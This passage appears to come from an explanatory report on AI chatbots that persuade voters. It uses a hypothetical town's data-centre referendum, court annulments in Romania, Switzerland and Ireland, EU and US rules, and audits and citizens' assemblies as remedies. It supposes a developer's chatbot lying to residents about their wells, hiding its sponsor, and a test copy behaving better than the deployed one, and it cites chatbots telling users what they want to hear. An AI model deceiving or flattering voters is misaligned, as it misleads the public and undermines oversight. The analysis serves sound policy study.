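The experiments suggest roughly how far persuasion could shift a vote. In the study of college fees, one conversation raised support by about 13 percentage points. If 76% of a town's voters oppose a data centre, at most 24% support it, and a gain of that size across the whole electorate would raise support to no more than 37%. In a town with 48% in favour and 52% against, a gain of just over two points would produce a majority.

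## What courts do with votes won by improper means

If the invented town approves the data centre by 10,001 votes to 9,999, residents who think the campaign was unfair can ask a court to cancel the result. Courts in Romania, Switzerland and Ireland have decided whether improper influence on voters was serious enough to cancel a national vote. The Romanian and Swiss courts cancelled theirs, but the Irish Supreme Court let the result stand.

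### Romania's cancelled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who reported a campaign budget of zero, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. After a recount, the Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president declassified notes from four security bodies, including the domestic and foreign intelligence services. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the court unanimously annulled the whole election.

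Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (2025) summarises the court's reasoning. Relying on the notes, the judges found that a campaign had promoted one candidate aggressively by misusing social media algorithms. The candidate's material lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on election advertising, and the judges did not believe that such a campaign had cost nothing. They concluded that undeclared money and hidden promotion had denied the other candidates an equal chance and denied voters correct information. According to OSW's *Romania* (2024), the judges also blamed AI, but Dobrescu doesn't explain what the AI did.

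Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference. That is a fair criticism of anyone who blamed Russia, but it doesn't answer the finding about money, since hiding campaign spending breaks the rules whoever pays. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the court's decision extreme and deeply concerning, and pointed out that it had ruled the other way four days earlier. Georgescu considered the decision a judicial coup, according to PISM (2024), a Polish research institute.

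In its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, examined when courts should cancel elections. It expressly declined to judge the Romanian annulment, but the Romanian group APADOR-CH, in a post titled *Venice Commission*, read the report as finding that the annulment had violated democratic standards.

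According to the commission, a court should cancel an election on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances and under clear rules, and it should hear from the people affected and explain why the evidence convinced it. The Romanian court acted on its own initiative under a broad clause of the constitution, and its judgment did not mention Romania's detailed law on cancelling presidential elections. The commission also lists Romania among the countries that seem to require a judge to find that irregularities more likely than not affected the result. Dobrescu's summary includes no estimate of how many votes the promotion changed.

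The commission distinguished between what a campaign says and how it operates. It doubted that the content of campaign messages could justify annulling an election, because candidates constantly accuse one another of spreading false information and free speech protects most of what they say. But secret funding can break election law even if every message is true. On this view, the Romanian court's strongest grounds were the undeclared money and the missing labels, rather than the AI or the misinformation.

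The court ordered a completely new election and ruled that the outgoing president should stay in office until a successor was sworn in, though he resigned in February 2025. Georgescu took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected it. The rejection doesn't show that the annulment was justified. As the commission notes, the European court has not applied the right to free elections to presidential contests. Election officials later barred Georgescu from the rerun, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025.

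### A wrong number in Switzerland

The Swiss case involved an official mistake rather than a hidden campaign. On 28 February 2016, voters rejected a proposal to end the "marriage penalty", which made some married couples pay more tax than unmarried ones. The Swiss Times' *Federal Court has overturned federal vote for the time being* gives the result as 1,664,224 to 1,609,152, or 50.8% to 49.2%.

The government had told voters in the official voting documents that the penalty affected about 80,000 two-earner couples. In June 2018 it admitted that the true figure was about 454,000. According to Swissvotes, officials had forgotten to count couples with children.

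The Federal Supreme Court annulled the result in April 2019, the first time it had done so for a national vote. The court said the government's incomplete and opaque information had violated citizens' freedom to vote, according to a statement quoted by The Local. Because the result was close and the errors were serious, the court thought the vote might have gone the other way. One judge called it "downright shocking" that nobody had corrected the figure.

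Most cantons had voted Yes, so the proposal lacked only a majority of individual votes. It would have passed if about 27,500 people, or one in 60 No voters, had switched to Yes. A switch of that size is plausible, because the official figure was less than a fifth of the true one, but nobody could prove that it would have happened. The proposal would also have defined marriage as a union between a man and a woman, and people who voted No for that reason would presumably have done so whatever the tax figures were. It was enough for the court that the result could have been different, so it didn't require proof.

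The same court had refused to cancel an earlier vote on corporate tax, even though the official figures for that vote were also "completely off", as Swissinfo reports. The reform was already in force, and the judges worried about legal certainty. The marriage vote was much easier to undo because voters had rejected the proposal, so the law had not changed. A town's vote to approve a data centre is more like the corporate tax vote. If a false figure comes to light only after the developer has signed a lease and built the data centre, opponents may be too late to undo the vote.

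Switzerland never repeated the 2016 vote. Swissinfo reports that the party behind the proposal withdrew it to write a new version without the definition of marriage. Voters eventually abolished the penalty in a separate referendum, according to Deloitte's *Switzerland abolishes marriage penalty in historic referendum*.

### Ireland and the test of material effect

In *McKenna* (1995), Ireland's Supreme Court ruled that the government must not spend public money on promoting one side in a referendum. Before a referendum on children's rights in November 2012, the government spent €1.1 million on a booklet, a website and advertisements. Mark McCrystal sued, and two days before the vote the Supreme Court ruled that the material was not fair, equal or impartial.

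In *McCrystal v The Minister for Children and Youth Affairs*, one of the judges, Murray (2012), wrote that Ireland's constitutional democracy owes its legitimacy "exclusively to the consent of the people". The government had broken the rules by using public money to help one side of a referendum, though ministers could still campaign for a Yes vote. The government's material used measured language and never openly asked for a Yes vote, but it omitted the opponents' case, and slogans such as "Protecting children" implied that No voters were failing to protect them. Murray did not have to decide whether any of the claims were false, and nobody accused the officials of bad faith.

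Yes won by 58% to 42%. Joanna Jordan, who had campaigned for No, asked the courts to annul the result because of the government's material. Her expert witness, the political scientist Michael Bruter, used a survey taken after the vote to show that people who had received the booklet were more likely to have voted Yes. The Irish Times' *High Court rejects attempt to have children's referendum result annulled* reports that the High Court judge accepted the correlation but not that the booklet had caused people to vote Yes. The government's experts said nobody could measure its effect without a properly designed study during the campaign. The website had only 23,309 visitors, fewer than 1% of voters, and the judge thought it impossible to separate the effect of the advertisements from that of the rest of the campaign.

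Jordan appealed, and in 2015 all seven Supreme Court judges rejected her case. But they clarified the test of material effect, which a challenger must meet to overturn a referendum. According to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects appeal on Children's Referendum*, the challenger must show that it is "reasonably possible" that the irregularity affected the result, but not that it probably did. The judges wanted to identify the point at which a reasonable person would no longer trust the result. A stricter test might have made it practically impossible to challenge a referendum, and a looser one would have made it too easy to overturn the people's decision.

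It is not entirely clear how strict this test is. The newspaper also reports that one judge, Donal O'Donnell, described it as whether an effect was "reasonably probable", which sounds harder to satisfy. But Jordan's evidence fell well short on either wording. About one in seven Yes voters would have had to vote No without the government's campaign for No to win, far more than we would expect a booklet and some advertisements to sway. Another judge, Frank Clarke, said a court might reach a very different finding if the margin were very small.

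Courts don't always overturn a result, even when the margin is very small. In 1995 Irish voters legalised divorce by about 9,000 votes out of more than 1.6 million, after the government had unlawfully paid for advertisements supporting a Yes vote. The Supreme Court let the result stand because the challenger, Des Hanafin, had not proved that the campaign materially affected it (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court cannot interfere with findings by lower court*). The clarified test might have given him a better chance.

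### What the cases have in common

| | Romania | Switzerland | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who influenced voters | A candidate's campaign and online promoters | The government | The government |
| What rule they broke | Laws on campaign money and advertising labels | Voters' right to proper official information | The ban on spending public money on one side |
| How false or hidden the influence was | Hidden funding and, the court found, disinformation | A large error that nobody corrected | Open but one-sided |
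| How close the vote was | A first round in which nobody won a majority | 50.8% to 49.2% | 58% to 42% |
| What happened to the result | Annulled | Annulled | Upheld |

In each case the judges found that somebody had broken a rule. None of the courts treated effective or even one-sided persuasion as enough by itself to cancel a vote. The breach didn't have to be dishonest, since the Swiss government had made a mistake and the Irish officials had tried to follow the law. The margin mattered in Switzerland and Ireland because it affected how plausible it was that the result would have been different without the breach.

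Courts also expect more from governments than from private campaigners, because a government represents the people on the losing side too and spends their money. After Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, Jordan complained that the health minister had campaigned for a Yes. According to the Irish Court of Appeal's judgment in *Jordan v Ireland* (2018), the High Court held that he was entitled to do so. A private company would normally be at least as free to argue for one side.

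### The vote on the data centre

American law is broadly similar. People who contest an election allege that fraud, illegality or other problems changed the outcome or made it uncertain, according to UCLA School of Law (2022). A majority of two votes makes it easy to argue that the outcome was uncertain, but the town's opponents would still need to show something improper had happened.

If the developer's chatbot gave only accurate facts in favour of the data centre and the developer followed campaign spending rules, the result would almost certainly stand. Courts generally don't void a vote just because lawful private persuasion was one-sided, even if that persuasion changed the result.

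Suppose instead that the chatbot falsely told residents that the data centre would take no water from their wells. A court's response would depend on local law, because many false campaign claims don't break any election rule. Opponents would have a better case if the developer had also hidden spending it was legally required to declare. They would have the strongest case if the council had printed the false claim in its official guide to the vote, or had illegally used public money to pay for the chatbot.

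A court might therefore cancel the vote over a false sentence in the council's leaflet but not over the same sentence in 4,000 conversations with the developer's chatbot. Courts have good reason to treat the two differently, because residents should be able to trust official information, and judges who had to check every campaigner's claims would soon be deciding political arguments. But the difference is harder to defend if most residents learned about the data centre from the chatbot and never opened the leaflet.

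### Proving what a private conversation did

Murray thought the text itself, which anyone could read, was the best evidence of whether the Irish material was biased. A chatbot has no single text, because it may tell each resident something different. The developer probably has transcripts, and a judge might order it to hand them over. They would be a much better record than anyone has of what canvassers say on doorsteps. But residents would first need enough evidence to bring a case, and they may have only a few screenshots.

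Proving how the conversations affected the vote would be even harder. When officials lose or double-count ballots, a court can often compare the number of affected votes with the margin. Nobody can count misled voters this way, because the ballot is secret. If people who talked to the chatbot were more likely to vote Yes, the reason might be that residents who already liked the data centre were more willing to chat, which is the same problem Jordan had with the booklet. A randomised test during the campaign could have measured the effect, but only the developer could easily have run one, and it would have had little reason to share results that might lose it the vote.

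Opponents would also have to separate the effect of the false claims from the effect of the chatbot. If the developer was allowed to use a chatbot, the court would have to consider how people would have voted after talking to one that made only true claims. In the debating experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so the developer could argue that true claims would have won over just as many residents. This is a good argument about most voters, but a weak one about those who would have voted No if they had known the truth about their wells.

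The court's choice of test matters most when the result is close but not extremely close. Under the earlier assumptions, 4,000 conversations just before the vote would produce about 400 extra Yes votes. If Yes won by two votes, it is easy to believe that false claims changed the result. If Yes won by 1,000, the result would stand, because Yes would have won even without the chatbot's votes. If Yes won by 200, the false claims would have had to account for at least 100 of the 400 votes. A judge might find this reasonably possible but not more likely than not, so the result would be overturned under the Irish test but stand under one that required stronger proof.

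### Valid but not necessarily legitimate

When a court upholds a vote, the result is legally valid and officials may act on it, but the ruling doesn't settle how much authority the result has as an expression of what people wanted. O'Donnell called the Irish government's campaign an "unacceptable interference" with the will of the people, yet he and the other judges let the result stand. Courts have good reasons to uphold flawed votes, such as the need for a final decision and the lack of proof that the flaw mattered, but these reasons don't show that the voters were well informed.

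Courts can also annul a vote when nobody misled the voters. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled the 2016 presidential runoff because officials had broken rules on counting postal votes and had given results to selected media early. It found no evidence of intentional fraud. Alexander Van der Bellen, who had won the annulled runoff, also won the repeat that December.

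## Ways to check and protect public approval

If a court cancels the invented town's vote, it will probably do so months after the campaign, when the developer may already have its lease. It would be better to catch a misleading chatbot before polling day, or to plan the vote so that one chatbot can't do much damage.

### What informed residents would think

To look for signs that a campaign has misled people, a town can compare their opinions with those of similar people who have studied the question properly. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what such people would think. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them a balanced briefing and divide them into small groups to discuss the issue. Participants also question experts who disagree with one another, then take the survey again. Their second answers are evidence of what the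 public would think if everyone had the same time and information.

Suppose the town did this with 200 residents and support for the data centre fell from 48% to 35%, while people who used the developer's chatbot were moving towards Yes. That would be a good reason to examine the chatbot's messages. But a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the poll couldn't show which side ought to win a close vote.

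*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used earlier deliberative polls to judge how chatbots influence people. The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls and recruited 4,088 Americans to each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants were assigned to discuss a subject from the polls, such as taxes or climate policy, and the rest to discuss travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, and they encouraged participants to use the chatbot to explore their own views.

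Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations, and the six models had similar effects. Conversations about travel produced no such pattern. The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the chatbots hardly changed it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than people with opposing views do, but they didn't test this.

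Just over half of the proposals were about chatbots (34 in the paper's summary, 36 in its full list), so the benchmark partly tests how chatbots influence opinions about chatbots. These proposals came from a 2023 forum run with Meta, which makes chatbots.

A chatbot can also move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll without giving them good reasons. If an honest briefing on tax revenue would raise support for the data centre by five points, a chatbot that gave double the true figure would probably raise it too, and so pass the test. Hewitt and colleagues accept that chatbots may change people's minds in quite different ways from a discussion, and they don't want companies to train models to match the polls. Unlike the developer's chatbot, the models they tested had no side to argue for, so the results are more reassuring about general assistants than about campaign chatbots.

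A mismatch may be more useful, particularly if a chatbot moves opinion in a direction that benefits its maker. It would show the town where to look for misleading claims, but it wouldn't prove that the chatbot had misled anyone, since the chatbot might have given people accurate information that the briefing left out.

### If the town were in Europe

The European Union's main law on campaign advertising, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers local referendums and applies to companies as well as parties. Whoever publishes a political advertisement must label it, name the sponsor and anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and disclose the spending. The regulation also provides for a public repository that keeps online advertisements for seven years after they last run.

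These rules would probably apply if the developer paid an agency to run its chatbot, but probably not if it built the chatbot itself and put it on its own website. This is because the labelling rules cover advertising services, not what an organisation does in-house. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a candidate who doesn't have to label a post on her own social media account. An AI company could use this exception more easily than most organisations because it already has the model and the engineers.

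Another rule could make the problem worse. In the three months before a referendum, agencies may not sell political advertising services to companies controlled by owners outside the EU, with an exception for some foreign residents who can vote. An American-owned developer therefore couldn't hire a European agency, which would have had to label the campaign, but it might still be able to run its own unlabelled chatbot.

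The limits on targeting are harder to avoid because they also apply to in-house campaigns. A campaign may use someone's personal data to target online political advertising only if it collected the data from her and she explicitly consented to this use. It may not profile her using sensitive information such as her political opinions or health. The developer couldn't buy a file on the retired bus driver and have the chatbot tailor its case to her. It is less clear how the limits apply if she mentions her pension during the conversation and the chatbot builds its next argument around it.

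None of these rules requires the advertisement to be true. They may not apply if the council decides on the lease without a referendum, because outside elections and referendums the regulation covers only lawmaking and decisions of general application. A zoning law for the whole town would be covered, but a lease for one site probably wouldn't.

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that deliberately lied to residents about their wells might be banned if the wells were likely to run dry. Significant harm from an exaggerated tax figure would be much harder to show, and a chatbot that was only one-sided would almost certainly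 be legal.

The Act also has a "high-risk" category for systems meant to influence votes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include the example of a chatbot that political actors use to persuade voters to support a policy. Local referendums count, and it doesn't matter who uses the chatbot or whether it works, so the developer's chatbot would very likely be high-risk. It would still be legal, but its provider would have to assess and manage its risks.

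In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, so they won't protect a town that votes next spring. Systems already on the market before the December 2027 date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

General assistants such as ChatGPT are harder to classify. Under the draft, an assistant isn't high-risk if it has sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or giving only neutral election information. The European Partnership for Democracy, which analysed the draft in *Intentionality Unlocked*, thinks an assistant without such safeguards could be high-risk, but finds the rule unclear. The Commission is due to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

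### American states and AI companies

American campaigns face fewer rules. California and North Dakota have rules on identifying virtual assistants, but judging by the disclosure experiments, these probably do little to reduce persuasion. Many states restrict deepfakes in elections, but those laws mostly concern fake images and recordings of candidates, so they wouldn't cover a false sentence about groundwater.

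AI companies also set their own rules on political use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban in September 2025 to allow more political uses, but still prohibited deception and voter targeting. The developer's chatbot would have broken OpenAI's rule, and might have broken Anthropic's if it used residents' profiles.

These policies work only if companies enforce them. In the experiments comparing chatbots with advertisements, the models almost never refused to campaign. A company can also change its policy before an election, and it can't easily supervise a model that a campaign has downloaded. If an AI company wanted to campaign for its own data centre, it would have to enforce the policy against itself.

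| Rule | Applies from | Would it cover the developer's chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| EU advertising labels | October 2025 | Probably, if another firm runs it for pay; probably not if the developer does |
| EU limits on targeting | October 2025 | Probably, if it uses personal data |
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | Only if significant harm is likely |
| EU duty to disclose that it is an AI | August 2026 | Yes |
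| EU high-risk duties | December 2027 | Very likely, unless it is an older system without significant changes |
| California and North Dakota disclosure rules | Already | Probably, if it counts as part of a campaign |
| AI companies' policies | Varies | Depends on the company and its enforcement |

### Inspecting the chatbot

Few of these rules would let residents know whether the chatbot was accurate. The town could also make every campaign publish its chatbot's instructions, the facts it gave the chatbot, and what it had trained the model to achieve. A reporter could then see whether the developer had instructed the chatbot to hide its sponsor or play on parents' fears.

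Instructions can look harmless, though. An instruction to use facts and evidence made GPT-4o less accurate, which nobody would guess from reading it. A public test copy of the chatbot would help more, because journalists and the No campaign could question it while posing as different residents, such as a pensioner with a well.

The developer might make the test copy behave better than the real one, so an independent auditor should also read some real conversations with the names removed. The auditor wouldn't need many. If 200 of the chatbot's 4,000 conversations contained a false claim about the wells, a random sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time. This check works only if the developer hands over complete records and the auditor recognises the claim as false.

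Inspecting conversations intrudes on privacy, because people tell chatbots about their debts and illnesses. Reading 60 conversations is much less intrusive than publishing 4,000, but the chatbot should still warn residents before they start that their conversation may be read. Inspections also put political freedom at risk, because a council that favours the data centre could use them to harass its opponents. If the rules covered only chatbots, they might be a greater burden on a residents' group that can't afford any other way to campaign than on a developer that can buy television advertisements.

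### Giving the other side a hearing

An American town can't simply limit what the developer spends, because in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred companies from spending to influence certain ballot measures. The town can instead make it easier for residents to hear the other side. Its official voting page could link to both campaigns' chatbots, or offer a single chatbot that gives each campaign's claims alongside the other's reply. A resident who asked about her well would see the developer's forecast and the opponents' objections to it.

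This would help only people who used it, and in Wisconsin fewer than one in 100 voters replied to a campaign's chatbot. Two official sides might also leave out residents who would accept the data centre if its water use were strictly limited. The town would have to pay for both sides or neither, to avoid the complaint that Irish judges upheld against their government.

### Checking who is speaking

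Fake comments need a different remedy. In California, a bill responding to cases like the 20,000 emails about gas appliances became law on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The California Senate's bill analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), says the March version was meant to make clear that an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" under laws on open meetings, public records and environmental review, among others, so that agencies could ignore its comments.

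But those 20,000 emails were sent in people's names, so an agency still has to find out whether each person agreed to send one. The definition doesn't help with that. The agency also shouldn't reject every comment that AI helped to write. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), another analysis of the bill, notes that AI has made it easier for people to take part by helping them draft comments. A resident who struggles to write in English may need that help to comment.

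Checking who sent a comment therefore makes more sense than checking its prose. Experts who spoke to Planning Magazine suggested asking commenters for their ZIP code or their connection to the issue, or confirming their identities and then letting them comment anonymously. A ZIP code is easy to provide but easy to fake, since a company with a database of names probably has addresses too. Asking for official identification would stop more fakes but put off people who worry about data leaks. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, warned that tighter checks would discourage real people from commenting.

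A reasonable compromise would be to send each supposed author a link and count the comment only after they confirm it. That would catch many comments sent without the named person's knowledge, though not those sent from invented email accounts. It also wouldn't filter out comments from real residents whom a chatbot had misled.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly resembles a deliberative poll, but its members usually meet for longer and write recommendations. Revel and Pénigaud point out that people in a deliberative poll can choose only among options someone else has set. An assembly in the town could recommend the data centre on condition that it used recycled water, even if the developer had never offered that.

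The assembly could meet before the vote and publish its findings for everyone else. Oregon has tried this with several state ballot measures since 2010. A panel of about 20 randomly chosen voters questions both campaigns and writes a statement for the official voters' pamphlet. Voters get a short summary from people with no stake in either campaign, and they still decide the measure themselves.

The organisers of an assembly have a lot of power over it because they choose the question, the experts and the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can choose briefing material completely neutrally. Several of the proposals they took from the Meta forum are about how humanlike a chatbot should be and whether it should use past conversations, but none is about whether companies should need a licence to release one. Participants could have discussed every proposal fairly without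 reaching the question that mattered most to Meta's critics.

The town could reduce this risk by letting both campaigns comment on the briefing and letting members call their own witnesses and change the question. It should also treat the result as advice, because the other residents never chose the members to decide for them. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using AI-generated summaries of public opinion to make binding decisions or to justify decisions after the fact. A council could misuse an assembly in the same way by calling one only after promising the developer a lease.

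### Approval that expires

The town could require a second vote before construction starts, because much of a chatbot's effect fades. If only 40% of the 401 people the chatbot won over still favoured the data centre a month later, the Yes side would fall to about 9,760 votes and lose.

The developer would presumably run its chatbot again before the second vote. But the delay would still help, because opponents would have time to answer its claims and somebody could test the wells. A ban on campaigning in the last month would let more of the effect fade, but it would silence honest campaigners too.

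Renewal votes work best when a decision is easy to reverse. A county could approve an AI system for screening welfare claims for two years, then publish the system's error rate and vote again. If the approval lapsed automatically, supporters would have to make the case for keeping the system. Even then, the county might feel it had no choice if it had dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

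No developer would build a billion-dollar data centre with permission to run it for only two years. A town could instead approve the building permanently but make the developer renew its water permit every five years. An expiry date wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download, so its developer would need to show lasting public support before releasing it.

Refusals can expire as well. Maine's six-month moratoriums give towns time to learn more without rejecting data centres forever.

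The people who write these rules may also want a particular result. A council that favours the data centre could schedule the renewal vote for a month when few people turn out, or choose a friendly organiser for the assembly. The town would do better to settle all this before any developer arrives, while nobody knows which side the rules will help. Harwood's charter amendment would have done something similar for future projects, but voters rejected it.
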